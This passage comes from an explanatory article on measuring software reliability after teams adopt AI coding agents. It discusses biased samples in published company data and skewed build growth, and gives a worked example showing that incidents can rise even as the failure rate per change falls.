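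The companies that publish their results are not a random sample either. Anthropic sells the tools and employs people who know them unusually well. A company whose failures had tripled would have little reason to write about it. Faros's customers may be unusual in a different way, because a company worried about its engineering has more reason to buy monitoring software.

Companies also differ in how much their output has grown. CircleCI (2026), which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code, counted how often its customers ran it. The average rose by 59 per cent in a year, but the median team's count rose by only 4 per cent, while the busiest 5 per cent of teams nearly doubled theirs. Those teams therefore account for much of the growth, and the load on reviewers may have barely changed for many others.

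Finally, the studies measure different things, and reverts, bugs and incidents can move in different directions in the same company.

### More failures at a lower rate

A falling failure rate per change is compatible with more harm to users. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month, and 20 of them cause an incident, a rate of 2 per cent. The team then adopts agents, which add 1,500 small changes a month, and one in 150 of those causes an incident. That adds 10 incidents:

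| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Incidents | 20 | 30 |
| Incidents per change | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The failure rate per change has fallen by 40 per cent, although the original kind of change fails as often as before. Users experience 50 per cent more incidents because there are 2.5 times as many changes. If the number of changes is multiplied by k, total incidents fall only if the rate drops by more than 1 − 1/k, which here is 60 per cent.

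The team might still be right to accept the extra ten incidents. Most customers will probably be better off if the 1,500 small changes fix things that had annoyed them for years and the new incidents last a few minutes each, but not if one of those incidents exposes their addresses. To judge this, a company needs to know how many failures there were, how many people each one affected, and how badly. The four common measures leave out the last two.
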